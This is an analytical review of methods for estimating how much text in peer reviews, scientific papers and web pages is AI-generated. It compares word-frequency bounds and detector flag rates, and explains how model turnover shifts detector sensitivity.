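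Estimates of AI use were higher for reviews submitted within three days of the deadline, for reviewers who rated their confidence at 2 or less out of 5, and for reviewers who replied less to authors afterwards. They were lower for reviews containing "et al.", which Liang and colleagues used as a sign that a review cited literature. At ICLR 2024, the estimate for reviews of papers on datasets and benchmarks was 20.9%, about twice the conference average.

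These patterns make it less likely that the rise is only a general change in academic vocabulary, which should affect early and late reviews alike. But hurried or unsure reviewers may always have relied more on stock phrases. Splitting pre-ChatGPT reviews the same way would show whether they did. The patterns also don't show that ChatGPT made reviews worse since, as Liang and colleagues point out, reviewers who used it might have cited less literature anyway.

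### ICLR and ICML in 2025 and 2026

Most estimates for later conferences come from document detectors. Shen and Wang also ran their detector on about 1,900 ICLR reviews a year. It flagged 0.1% in 2022, none in 2023, 7.3% in 2024 and 20.0% in 2025. The 2022 and 2023 reviews were written before ChatGPT, so they serve as a control. The detector was trained on reviews that were wholly human or wholly AI, so Shen and Wang expect it to miss many reviews that people drafted and a model polished. Its figure for ICLR 2024 is lower than the mixture method's, but it counts reviews rather than sentences.

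The commercial estimate for ICLR 2026 is similar. In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) used his company's EditLens model, which sorts texts into five grades from fully human to fully AI. It classed 15,899 reviews as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half of all reviews. As a check, Emi ran the model on all ICLR reviews from 2022. It graded about one human review in 1,000 as "lightly edited", one in 10,000 as "heavily edited" and none as "fully AI". False positives on human writing therefore can't account for the 21%.

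Reviews that mix human and AI work are harder to classify. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, built a test set of 50,156 reviews with known degrees of AI involvement, starting from human reviews of 2013 to 2017. Pangram labelled them as follows:

- It classed none of the human reviews as "AI" or "mixed". This may be optimistic, because the old reviews are public and could have been in its training data.
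- It classed 3.1% of human reviews as "AI" after a model had only polished them, and about 20% when loosely worded polishing prompts let the model add content.
- It classed 92.6% of reviews as "AI" when a model had expanded a person's key points, typically turning about 160 words into 680.
- It classed 97% to 99% of reviews as "AI" when a model had written them from the paper alone.

Saha and colleagues conclude that the 21% probably includes many reviews with real human input. Strict polishing can explain little of it. Even if all the other ICLR reviewers had polished a human draft, a 3.1% error rate would account for fewer than three of the 21 points. Reviews that AI expanded from human notes could explain far more, because Pangram classifies nearly all of them as AI text. Evasion, by contrast, lowers the estimate. After a commercial "humanizer" rephrased fully AI-written reviews, Pangram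 labeled only 44.6% of them "AI" and another 48.2% "mixed".

Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026), in *Sem-Detect*, use a different definition. Their detector breaks a review into separate claims and compares these with the claims that several models make about the same paper. Models tend to raise the same points, whereas people raise more unusual ones, so the detector can separate a human assessment in machine prose from a machine's assessment. On reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers, the two detectors disagreed sharply:

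| | Fully AI | AI-edited | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| EditLens | 24% | 32% | 44% |
| Sem-Detect | 5% | 61% | 34% |

Accounting for Sem-Detect's known error rates narrows the gap in the human column. In tests it labelled 35% of purely human reviews as AI-edited and about 64% correctly, so the true human share could be as high as 53%. The error rates explain little of the gap in the first column. Sem-Detect caught 91% of AI reviews from models it had trained on and about 65% of those from unfamiliar models and prompts, and correcting its 5% estimate for the lower rate gives less than 8%. The rest of the gap probably comes from how the two detectors define an AI review. If a reviewer supplies the ideas and a model writes the text, EditLens will usually count the review as AI, while Sem-Detect is designed to count it as edited. The widely quoted 21% is a reasonable estimate of the share of reviews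 worded by a model, but it may be several times the share in which a model also judged the paper.

A 2026 experiment at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) provided a rare check on such labels. The experiment, described in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 1,920 reviewers either to a ban on language models or to a policy that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing text. Pangram classed 48.2% of sampled reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the looser policy. Because assignment was random, false positives should be about equally common in both groups, so the 12.8-point difference is good evidence that the rule changed how people wrote.

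The level of AI use under the ban is less certain because three measures of it differ widely. Pangram classified about half of the randomised group's reviews as AI or mixed. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a model. The organisers also hid instructions in the submitted PDFs that made a chatbot insert two odd phrases into its output. This trap caught about 1.5% of some 53,000 reviews. It has almost no false positives, but it catches only people who uploaded the PDF and kept the phrases. The survey had 1,486 respondents, excluded reviewers the organisers had caught, and relied on people admitting that they broke the rules. Given Pangram's record on old reviews, underreporting seems likelier than false positives to explain most of the gap.

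Under the looser policy, reported AI use instead exceeded detected AI text. Of the surveyed reviewers, 91.5% said they had used a model, but Pangram classed over a third of the reviews as human-written. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a paper and then writes the review alone has used AI but produced no AI text. Detector studies that report "AI use" are therefore measuring only the presence of AI text.

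### Estimates for scientific papers

Liang and several of his co-authors soon began studying papers too. Their first study covered 950,000 papers from arXiv, the biology server bioRxiv and the Nature journals, according to *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, 2026). *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) reports that the study's estimates of AI text for early 2024 ranged from about 7% for Nature journals to 17% for computer science preprints.

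An extended version, a chapter of *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), covers 1,121,912 papers up to September 2024. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* reports that the estimate for computer science had reached 22% by that month. Estimates for mathematics and the Nature journals remained lower. Estimates were higher for short papers, papers in crowded research areas and papers whose first authors often post preprints.

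Mixture estimates depend on the AI text used as a reference. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) compares two such estimates for the same computer science abstracts from early 2024, 18% from Liang's group and 35% from another team. Holzwarth and colleagues attribute the gap to the different prompts and models the teams used to produce their AI text. A reported interval of a few tenths of a point therefore captures little of the true uncertainty, at least for papers. Using only changes in word frequency, with no AI reference text, Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 89% of biomedical papers showed signs of AI writing in December 2025.

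The two sets of estimates that Elazar and Antoniak made for ordinary computer science papers also imply very different growth:

| Abstracts on arXiv | 2023 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture estimate, corrected | 6.2% | 18.9% | 3 times |
| Pangram | 2.7% | 23.3% | 9 times |

In 2023 the mixture estimate was more than double Pangram's, but by 2025 it was the lower of the two. One possible reason is that the mixture method picks up light rewriting, which was common early on, while Pangram mainly detects heavier use, which came later. Another is that the mixture method's list of telltale adjectives comes from older models and fits newer ones less well. *Large Language Model Turnover* found that a detector based on word frequencies can also fail on newer models. The two explanations have opposite implications for how fast AI writing spread, and the figures alone are not enough to tell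 which is right. Pangram's estimate does have a good control. Besides its clean record on computer science abstracts from before ChatGPT, Pangram flagged only one of 5,000 older PNAS abstracts in *Large Language Model Turnover*.

Full papers contain a smaller share of AI text than their abstracts. Emi classed 61% of ICLR 2026 submissions as mostly human-written, and 9% had more than half of their text flagged. Pangram flagged no ICLR or NeurIPS papers from before 2022, though some of those papers were in its training data. The organisers of the NeurIPS 2026 position paper track rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, because Pangram had flagged large parts of the text.

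Earlier studies found less AI text in mathematical writing than in other fields, but the gap has since narrowed somewhat. *SnapJudge* (2026) took a random proof and a random prose passage from arXiv papers of every month since 2018 and ran a detector built for formula-heavy text on them. The developers set it to flag 0.01% of human passages. On passages from 2018, 2019 and 2021, it flagged 0.008% of proofs and 0.003% of prose. By August 2026 it flagged 17.6% of proofs. Because it flagged so few of the earlier proofs, nearly all of the 2026 flags must reflect some change in how people produce proofs, whatever the exact share of AI text.

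### What these series say about ChatGPT's launch

The evidence is strongest for an effect from the arrival of chatbots in general. The estimated share of AI text in NeurIPS reviews stayed between 1.4% and 1.9% for four years, then rose to 9.1% in the first year after ChatGPT launched. An error in the reference text could change the size of that jump but probably didn't cause it, since the same reference text produced nearly flat estimates before the launch.

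Conferences review papers only once a year, so each series has only one data point per year. ICLR's reviewers finished one round just before ChatGPT came out and the next about a year later. GPT-4 (March 2023) and several rival chatbots also came out between those rounds. The rise from 1.6% to 10.6% therefore combines the effects of all these releases and of people learning to use the chatbots over that year.

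Estimates for the Nature journals also show that a launch doesn't have the same effect everywhere. Their reviewers got access to ChatGPT on the same day as ICLR's, but the mixture estimate for 2023 barely changed. Shen and Wang's detector found a rise at *Nature Communications* only later, which they suggest is linked to GPT-4o. The evidence for this is weak, because the detector flagged only eight of 460 reviews in all of 2024, so the steep growth between the third and fourth quarters involves at most eight reviews.

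Conference rules can also affect these numbers. ICML banned language models for all reviewers in 2025 and allowed limited use for many of them in 2026. In ICML's 2026 experiment, reviewers under the stricter and looser policies had access to the same models, but the looser policy alone raised the share of reviews with flagged text by about 13 points. That is more than the total rise at ICLR between 2023 and 2024. An increase in flagged ICML reviews from 2025 to 2026 could therefore come from the policy change rather than a newer model.

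Monthly data on papers show timing more precisely, but the trends don't always match what we would expect from model releases. *MELD* (2026) reports that the share of texts a detector flagged in arXiv's artificial intelligence category fell from 47% in January 2026 to 30% in June, although no company withdrew a chatbot in that period. Either AI researchers, who know these tools best, had begun to write differently with them, or newer models' text had become harder for that detector to recognise.

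## What can sudden changes in word frequency show?

The mixture method compares a corpus with a sample of AI text, so its estimates depend on the models and prompts used to produce the sample. An excess-word estimate needs no such sample because it uses words that appear more often than their earlier trend predicts. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues took the idea from studies of excess deaths, which compared deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic with the number expected from earlier years. Their paper, *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, came out in July 2025 and covers 15.1 million abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in PubMed, an index of biomedical research.

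### From word counts to a lower bound

For each word, Kobak and colleagues calculate f, the share of a year's abstracts that contain it at least once. They then project h, the share that would contain it if human writing had continued its earlier trend. For 2024 the projection is

h(2024) = f(2022) + 2 · max[f(2022) − f(2021), 0].

The formula adds twice the change from 2021 to 2022 to a word's 2022 frequency. If the word was becoming rarer, the formula keeps it at its 2022 level, which gives a higher projection and a lower excess than continuing the decline would. The formula leaves out 2023 because chatbots may already have affected that year. The excess is either the gap between the observed and projected frequencies, f − h, which suits common words, or their ratio, f/h, which suits rare ones.

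Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, counted 80 terms in 1.25 million articles published by MDPI. "Comprehensive", for example, appeared in 21.3% of articles in 2021, 22.9% in 2022 and 46.0% in 2024. If its share had kept rising by 1.6 percentage points a year after 2022, it would have been 26.1% in 2024. The actual share was 19.9 points higher, or about 1.8 times the projection.

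The gap sets a lower limit on prevalence, p. If a is the share of AI texts that contain the word, then

f = (1 − p)·h + p·a, so f − h = p·(a − h).

Since a − h can't exceed 1, p must be at least f − h. So if the projection is right, at least 19.9% of the 2024 articles were written or edited with a model. The true share is probably higher, because many AI texts don't contain the word.

Kobak and colleagues manually sorted the words with unusual rises into content words, such as "masks", and style words, such as "intricate". They found 379 style words in 2024. To get a higher bound than any single word gives, they counted abstracts that contained at least one word from a set. A set of 291 rarer words gave a gap of 13.6 percentage points, and a separate set of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", gave 13.4. They averaged the two and concluded that a model processed at least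 13.5% of 2024 abstracts, or about 200,000 papers. An earlier version, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2024), used abstracts only up to June 2024 and gave a bound of 10%.

Both sets of words were chosen to make the gap as large as possible, so the bound holds only if nothing else made those words more common. The best evidence on this point is a placebo test that runs the same calculation on earlier years. From 2013 to 2019, no word had a gap above one percentage point. In 2021 the pandemic produced 190 excess words, almost all of them content words such as "respiratory". In 2024 there were 454 excess words, almost all of them style words, and two thirds of the style words were verbs. The share of abstracts with at least one of "covid", "pandemic", "coronavirus" and "sars" exceeded its projection by 6.9 percentage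 points in 2021, about half the 2024 gap.

A new research topic brings new nouns, but it would not make authors in many fields start using the same verbs. A change in writing tools is therefore the most likely cause. The comparison doesn't identify the tool, and Kobak and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell one language model from another.

The bound also depends on how well authors hide AI use. It was about 5% for papers from the United Kingdom and Australia and about 20% for those from China, South Korea and Taiwan. Kobak and colleagues suggest that native speakers may use models just as often as non-native speakers but delete more of the words that sound unnatural.

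### Gray's count of surplus papers

In March 2024, Gray published a rougher version of this calculation in *ChatGPT "contamination"*. Gray searched the Dimensions database of scholarly articles for words that Liang and colleagues had found to be typical of AI-written peer reviews. At least one of ten such words, including "intricate" and "pivotal", appeared in 634,831 articles from 2022 and 752,334 from 2023. In earlier years the share of articles with such words had never grown by more than about 5%, so Gray allowed for 5% growth, which gives an expected 666,573 articles for 2023. The actual count was 85,761 higher, a surplus equal to 1.6% of all articles from 2023. Other combinations of words gave smaller surpluses, and the published range is 60,000 to 85,000.

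The 5% is deliberately high, because these words had grown by an average of only 1.1% a year. Using 1.1% would raise the surplus to about 110,000. Even this simple count depends on a guess about what would have happened without chatbots.

Gray repeated the analysis for 2024 in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) and found a surplus of about 730,000 articles, just over 12% of the total. Searches for "red", "blue" and "yellow" showed a surplus of only 0.6%, so better indexing of full texts can't explain the result. But part of the rise from under 2% to 12% comes from a change in Gray's word list. Other lists in the same study gave between 2.4% and 11.6%.

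### Words that were already rising

*Delving Into PubMed Records* (Matsui, 2025) compared 135 terms from word lists published in 15 studies with 84 control phrases common in medical papers, such as "placebo group". For each term or phrase, Matsui measured how far its 2024 frequency was from its median for 2000 to 2024, relative to its usual variation. By this measure, 103 of the 135 listed terms had risen unusually far, compared with only two of the controls. Seven controls had fallen unusually far.

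Two problems weaken this result as evidence for an effect of ChatGPT. Some of the 15 studies, including Kobak and colleagues' study of the same database, listed words because they had become more common after 2022, so the finding that these words rose in frequency is partly a result of how they were chosen. The test also shows that 2024 was unusual, but not when the change began.

In Matsui's yearly averages, the listed terms started to climb in 2020, well before ChatGPT, and climbed faster in 2023 and 2024. Matsui points out that the translation service DeepL and the writing assistant Grammarly spread in those years. It is also possible that the words were already coming into fashion and that language models learned them from recent text.

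The early growth may come mainly from common words. In MDPI's articles, "enhance" and "comprehensive" were already becoming more frequent between 2021 and 2022, while "delve" stayed at 0.5% and "underscore" fell from 0.8% to 0.7%. Rare words like "delve" and "underscore" are therefore cleaner evidence of a sudden change, although each gives only a small lower bound at first.

### How the projection affects the result

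The projection h estimates how often people would have used a word if chatbots had not existed. An excess-word estimate therefore relies on a causal assumption that nobody can directly check for the years after 2022.

In 2024, the share of articles containing "comprehensive" was 23.1 points above the projection if the word's use would have stopped growing in 2022, and 16.7 points above it if its use would have grown twice as fast as it did from 2021 to 2022. In 2025, when 55.9% of articles contained the word, the gaps were 33.0 and 23.4 points. The difference between the two estimates therefore grew from about six points to almost ten in one year. The excess is large under either assumption, so the choice of projection matters much more for the size of the rise than for whether there was one.

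Kobak and colleagues' base of two years is short, and both were pandemic years. Holzwarth and colleagues, a team that includes Kobak, instead fit a straight line to 2018–2022. They also tighten the bound. Since a can't exceed 1, the equation for f implies

p ≥ (f − h)/(1 − h).

For "comprehensive" in 2024, this raises the lower bound from 19.9% to 27%. They then choose the set of words that gives the highest bound with an acceptable standard error, and treat the result as an estimate of prevalence rather than a minimum. For 2024 abstracts they get 31%, more than twice the earlier 13.5%, though the two figures come from different collections of biomedical papers.

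On simulated data this method recovered the true share to within two points. However, the simulation took the human word frequencies as known, so it tested the arithmetic but not the projection. Errors in the projection also change the estimate more when h is large. In 2025, 95% of the papers contained at least one of a fixed set of 251 markers, up from 83% in 2022. If the human level had stayed at 83%, the formula would give an AI share of 71%. If it had drifted up to 88% without any AI use, the formula would give 58%.

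Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, used the full texts of 207,111 papers to test how much the estimated share of AI-assisted papers depends on assumptions about human writing. They counted marker words relative to each paper's length, estimating the human rate from papers from before 2020 and the AI-assisted rate from 392 papers whose authors disclosed using a model. They then compared three assumptions about how the human rate would have changed after 2020. Assuming it continued its earlier upward trend, they estimated that 54% of papers in 2025 were AI-assisted. Assuming it stayed at its 2020 level gave the highest estimate, up to 26 points more.

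Saad and Ting also tested Holzwarth and colleagues' method on ten neutral astronomy words, such as "galaxy" and "redshift", which should give an AI share of zero. The method returned 51%, more than the 47% it gave for the marker words. They conclude that a method built for abstracts doesn't transfer to texts thirty times longer. One reason is that almost every long paper contains at least one word from a set of common words. If h is 98% and f is 99%, the formula turns that one-point difference into an AI share of 50%.

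This casts doubt on the estimate, also based on full texts, that 89% of biomedical papers showed signs of AI writing in December 2025. Holzwarth and colleagues' figures for random 255-word excerpts are safer, because growth in paper length can't inflate them. Those figures were 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections in the same month.

### Markers that fade

A word list also goes out of date. The table combines Pew Research Center's counts of a fixed "AI vocabulary", which includes words such as "delve" and "interplay", with the rate at which Open Pangram flags .com pages.

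| | Jan 2023 | Jan 2024 | Jan 2025 | Jan 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vocabulary per 10,000 words | 11.9 | 25.7 | 24.8 | 26.0 |
| Em dashes per 10,000 words | 5.8 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 11.2 |
| .com pages flagged | 1.6% | 3.8% | 5.5% | 9.4% |

From January 2024 to January 2026, the flag rate grew about two and a half times while the frequency of AI vocabulary hardly changed. Someone looking only at word counts would conclude that AI writing on the web had stopped growing.

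The jump in 2023 is also hard to interpret. Between January and July, AI vocabulary rose by 9.5 words per 10,000, while the share of flagged .com pages rose by only about one point. If the word counts cover the same pages, the newly flagged pages could explain the jump only if about one in twelve of their words came from Pew's list. That rate is implausibly high, so much of the jump must come from a change in the mix of pages or from AI editing too light for the detector to flag.

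A general rise in false positives probably doesn't explain why the flag rate and the word counts diverge after 2024, because it would have shown up on .edu and .gov pages too. Open Pangram flagged only about 1% of .edu pages and 0.8% of .gov pages in January 2026, roughly half a point more than in 2021. The templates of commercial sites could still cause some false positives.

It is more likely that the words in AI-assisted text have changed. Thelwall and Kousha's yearly figures show how differently individual words behaved in MDPI's articles:

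| Share of articles containing | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "delve" | 0.5% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| "intricate" | 1.6% | 6.2% | 13.5% | 10.7% |
| "pivotal" | 4.5% | 8.3% | 17.9% | 18.0% |
| "underscore" | 0.7% | 2.9% | 11.7% | 21.0% |

Of the 80 terms, 30 became less common in 2025. Under Kobak and colleagues' projection, the gap for "delve" fell from 4.4 points in 2024 to 1.6 in 2025, while the gap for "underscore" grew from 11.0 to 20.3. Both 2025 gaps are valid lower bounds for the same articles, but only the one for "underscore" is informative about that year.

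In arXiv abstracts, "delve" and "intricate" began to decline in April 2024, just after several widely read papers had named such words as signs of ChatGPT. "Significant", which had attracted less attention, kept rising. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) attribute the decline to writers avoiding words known to suggest ChatGPT. Other researchers had attributed it to GPT-4o, but OpenAI released that model in May, and Geng and Trotta argue that its effect would have come later. The timing makes avoidance the better explanation for that first drop.

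Avoidance explains the later pattern less well. "Underscore" was also on published lists, yet its use nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) found that marker words spiked around 2024 and then faded at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, which fits either explanation.

*An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) gives more direct evidence that newer models are the cause. It compares published abstracts with text from models of different years. The Korean words for "emphasize" and "explore", which peaked in 2024–2025 and then declined, are among those that GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, uses most. The words still rising in 2026, such as those for "elucidate" and "structural", are ones that 2026 models use. This fits the finding in *Large Language Model Turnover* that vocabulary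 can shift sharply between versions of a model.

If AI-assisted papers come to use marker words less, word frequencies can hide growth in AI use. Saad and Ting estimate that AI-assisted astronomy papers used marker words 3.5 times as often as other papers in 2023 but only 1.5 times as often by 2026. Over the same period, their estimate of the share of papers that were AI-assisted rose, reaching 87% in the first half of 2026. These figures depend on assuming that authors who disclose AI use write like those who use it without disclosing it. If the disclosing authors use marker words twice as often as the non-disclosing ones, the estimated share for 2025 rises by 22 percentage points.

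An analyst can also make a new word list each year. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) does this with Kobak and colleagues' method and estimates that models influenced 15.3% of the field's abstracts in 2024 and 26.9% in 2025. A new list includes words that current models use, but words that became popular for other reasons have also had more time to enter it. The 2025 list contains words that rose over three years instead of two, so the 2025 estimate relies even more on the pre-ChatGPT projection.

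## What happens to the trend when newer models appear?

Trained detectors go out of date much as word lists do, because they too learn from the models that existed when someone built them. This matters for trends because the sensitivity Se in the flag-rate equation is not a fixed property of a detector. It is an average over the models that people use at a date t:

Se(t) = Σ w(m, t) · Se(m).

Here Se(m) is the share of model m's texts that the detector flags, and w(m, t) is the share of all AI text at date t that comes from that model. Kristanto, Hakim and Yusuf (2025), in *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection*, also describe AI text as a mixture of sources in unobserved proportions. When many users move to a new model, the weighted average of Se(m) can rise or fall even if the detector and the amount of AI text stay the same. The average also falls as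 tools that disguise AI text from detectors spread.

A detector may not recognise text from a new model. In training, it learns a boundary between a set of human texts and a set of AI texts. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, point out that many different boundaries can separate those two sets perfectly, and that some of them will classify a later model's text as human.

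### Twenty-three model versions on the same abstracts

In *Large Language Model Turnover*, Kazuki Nakajima and Takayuki Mizuno measured how much Se(m) varies. They used 23 model versions, released by OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba between June 2023 and August 2026, to rewrite 4,000 PNAS abstracts published between 2009 and 2018. Each version reduced every abstract to key points and then expanded these into a new one. The researchers trained small neural classifiers on the pairs of original and rewritten abstracts, and set each classifier's threshold so that it flagged 1% of human abstracts outside its training data.

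The classifiers differed only in which versions supplied their AI training texts:

| AI texts in the training set | Share of rewrites caught |
|---|---|
| The version under test | Median 99.9% |
| That version and the company's earlier ones | Median 99.3% |
| Only the company's earlier versions | Above 85% for 18 of 20 versions; 26.6% for GPT-5; 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer |
| Only GPT-4 (June 2023) | At most 0.6% for any OpenAI version from GPT-5 on |
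| Only Qwen2.5 (September 2024) | 86% for Qwen3.8 (August 2026) |

The third row shows the usual situation just after a release, when nobody has yet trained a detector on the new model. It covers 20 versions because each company's earliest version has no predecessor. The lag did little harm for most releases. The two collapses came with GPT-5 in August 2025 and, a year later, with Muse-Glimmer, the first model in Meta's Muse family with downloadable weights.

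Detectors did not get steadily worse as models got newer. The detector trained only on Qwen2.5 still worked on an Alibaba model released almost two years later, while detectors trained on one Meta model failed on the next. A model's generation mattered more than the company that made it. A detector trained on OpenAI's GPT-4o of November 2024 caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Meta's Llama 3.3, released about two weeks later, but a detector trained on GPT-4 caught 0.2% of those by GPT-5.4, also from OpenAI.

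Vocabulary is the likeliest explanation. For each pair of versions, Nakajima and Mizuno compared the word frequencies P and Q in their rewrites with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD(P, Q) = ½·D(P‖M) + ½·D(Q‖M),

where M is the average of P and Q, and D(P‖M) = Σ P(word)·log₂[P(word)/M(word)] measures how far P departs from that average. The result is 0 for identical frequencies and 1 for texts with no words in common. The further apart two versions were, the worse a detector trained on one did on the other, with a rank correlation of −0.85 over 253 pairs. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer were also the two versions whose vocabulary lay furthest from that of their nearest predecessor.

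The correlation does not prove that vocabulary causes the failures. The collapses persisted with a word-count detector, other thresholds and two other rewriting prompts. The tests cover only abstracts from one journal and leave out Anthropic's Claude models. They also made detection easier by training the classifiers on the same kind of text they were tested on. Four public detectors without that advantage missed more than two thirds of each version's rewrites.

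### Commercial detectors after a release

A commercial detector trains on far more data, but its sensitivity also varies between models. Nakajima and Mizuno ran Pangram 3.3.2 on each model version's rewrites of 400 abstracts and counted a miss only when it called the text fully human-written. It missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. Classifiers trained only on GPT-5's predecessors had failed on GPT-5, yet it was the easiest version for Pangram to detect, presumably because the company had had months to train on it. Muse-Glimmer appeared about three months after Pangram 3.3.2. But across all 23 versions, the miss rate was not significantly related to the release date.

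The miss rate also depended on the subject. Averaged over all versions, Pangram missed 45.2% of rewrites in the health sciences and 26.5% in the social sciences. If authors in both fields used these 23 versions equally and 30% of abstracts in each field were AI text, Pangram would flag about 16% of health sciences abstracts and 22% of social sciences abstracts.

Ren and colleagues found such a gap after OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026. They had the model rewrite arXiv abstracts, and Pangram, which had been near-perfect on older models, labelled only 34.0% of the rewrites as AI or AI-assisted. Pangram version 3.3.2, released in May, performed much better.

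The company had reported the opposite one day after GPT-5.4's release. In *Does Pangram work on GPT-5.4?*, Masrour (2026) says that Pangram flagged 1,135 of 1,141 GPT-5.4 texts (99.5%) as fully AI-generated without having trained on that model. Ren and colleagues can't say for certain why the figures differ. They suggest that text length may have mattered, and that their prompt and abstracts may have been unlike anything in Pangram's training data.

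The second suggestion is plausible. Pangram generated its samples with its own system, across many uses and prompts, while Ren's were scientific abstracts rewritten with a single prompt. In Epoch AI's tests, Pangram 3.3.2 caught everything that models wrote from a plain prompt. When the models imitated an author, it missed 1% of the fiction, 4% of the blog posts and 25% of the scientific writing. The scientific misses included 16 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 33 passages and four of Claude Opus 4.8's 33. Both GPT-5.4 figures may therefore be right, the higher one for chatbot prose in general and the lower one for research abstracts.

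Pangram reports in its version 3.3 notes that detection improved threefold over version 3.2 for GPT-5.5 Pro and more than fourfold for Claude Opus 4.7. If these are ratios of detection rates, version 3.2 caught at most a third of GPT-5.5 Pro texts and less than a quarter of Claude Opus 4.7 texts, since no detector catches more than 100%. If they are ratios of miss rates, version 3.2 may have caught a much larger share.

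### Newer does not mean harder

AI text does not always become harder to detect as models improve, so flag rates don't necessarily understate recent growth. In *LLMTrace*, Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues (2025) looked for a trend in detectability across English and Russian texts by several dozen models. They trained two detectors to mark the AI passages within mixed texts, and scored them by F1, a number between 0 and 1 that combines the share of AI passages found with the share of marked passages that were AI text. One detector's F1 rose by 0.11 with each later year of model release. The other's rose less, and the increase was not statistically significant.

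Tolstykh and colleagues attribute this apparent advantage of newer models to the training data. The oldest models in the test were small open ones that were rare in the training data, while newer ones, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were well represented. They conclude that a model's age had no visible effect of its own. In a separate experiment, they removed every Llama model from the training data, and sensitivity to Llama 3.3 at a 1% false-positive rate fell only from 93.4% to 93.2%. This agrees with Nakajima and Mizuno's finding that detectors transfer well between companies within one generation. But the collection contains nothing as recent as GPT-5, so it could not have revealed the breaks that Nakajima and Mizuno found.

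A detector's sensitivity can rise or fall over time, depending on how closely the models in use at a given date resemble those in its training data. An analyst therefore can't assume that changes in sensitivity always hide growth in AI content.

### A fall and a rise with no change in AI text

Suppose 30% of the abstracts in some archive are AI-generated throughout 2026, and a detector has a false-positive rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 95%. It flags 0.30 × 95% + 0.70 × 1% = 29.2% of the abstracts. Then a model like GPT-5.4 comes out, half of the AI-generated abstracts now come from it, and the detector catches only 34% of that half. Average sensitivity falls to 64.5% and the flag rate to about 20%. Two months later, the developer retrains the detector and restores its old sensitivity.

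| | Average sensitivity | Flag rate | Rogan–Gladen estimate with Se = 95% | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 95% | 29.2% | 30.0% | 30% |
| After the release | 64.5% | 20.1% | 20.3% | 30% |
| After the detector update | 95% | 29.2% | 30.0% | 30% |

In a chart of these flag rates, AI writing seems to fall by a third when the model comes out and then jump by nine points in the month of the update. An analyst unaware of the update might credit the jump to whatever model came out that month. The Rogan–Gladen correction reproduces both the false drop and the false jump because it uses the old sensitivity.

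The fall in the flag rate can also hide growth in AI text. If the share of AI text rose from 30% to 40% while half of it moved to the new model, the flag rate would still drop from 29.2% to 26.4%. The share would have to reach 44% for the flag rate to stay level.

The false movement is p·ΔSe, the second term in the decomposition of a change in the flag rate, so it grows with the share of AI text. If only 5% of texts had been AI-generated, the same loss of sensitivity would have moved the flag rate by about 1.5 points. Sensitivity drift therefore matters far more for releases in 2025 and 2026 than for the first months after ChatGPT's launch. It could also explain the puzzling fall in flagged papers in arXiv's artificial intelligence category, from 47% to 30% in the first half of 2026. A drop in sensitivity from 95% to 61% would produce that fall if false positives were negligible and the true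 share stayed the same.

### Why the flags alone cannot settle it

Data from the control period can show the detector's false positive rate but not its sensitivity on later texts, so Visokay and colleagues have to make an assumption about how much sensitivity changed. If the flag rate doubles, the amount of AI text may have doubled, the detector may be catching twice the share of it, or both may have increased by smaller amounts.

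The statistical model makes a fairly strict assumption about each detector's sensitivity, which can shift only once, at the end of the control period. The shift has a standard deviation of 0.25 in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the share of AI text the detector catches. Open Pangram caught 72.5% of the fully AI-written English benchmark texts that it had not trained on. A shift of one standard deviation would change that to about 67% or 77%, while a fall to 34% would be 6.5 standard deviations. If only half of the AI text came from a model with the 34% rate, average sensitivity would still fall by 3.4 standard deviations. The statistical model would therefore attribute most of a loss as large as the one for GPT-5.4 to a fall in the amount of AI text.

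Because the shift happens only once, the estimated speed-up in growth, from 4.6 to 8.1 points a year after January 2025, rests on the assumption that sensitivity was the same in 2023 as in 2026. A rise in J of about 30% between January 2025 and August 2026 would be enough to produce the whole speed-up. Such a rise is plausible. The AI texts used to train Open Pangram came from four models of 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and it was near-perfect on other texts by the same four. The 72.5% comes from benchmarks that consist mostly of text by models from around 2023. As web authors replaced their 2023 models with those of 2025, the detector may have become more sensitive even though it did not change. The near-perfect scores overstate this effect, because the test texts shared their sources and prompts with the training texts, so drift more likely contributed only part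 of the speed-up. The direction of the drift after 2025 is uncertain, since many web authors have presumably moved on to models that Open Pangram was not trained on.

### Reducing the problem

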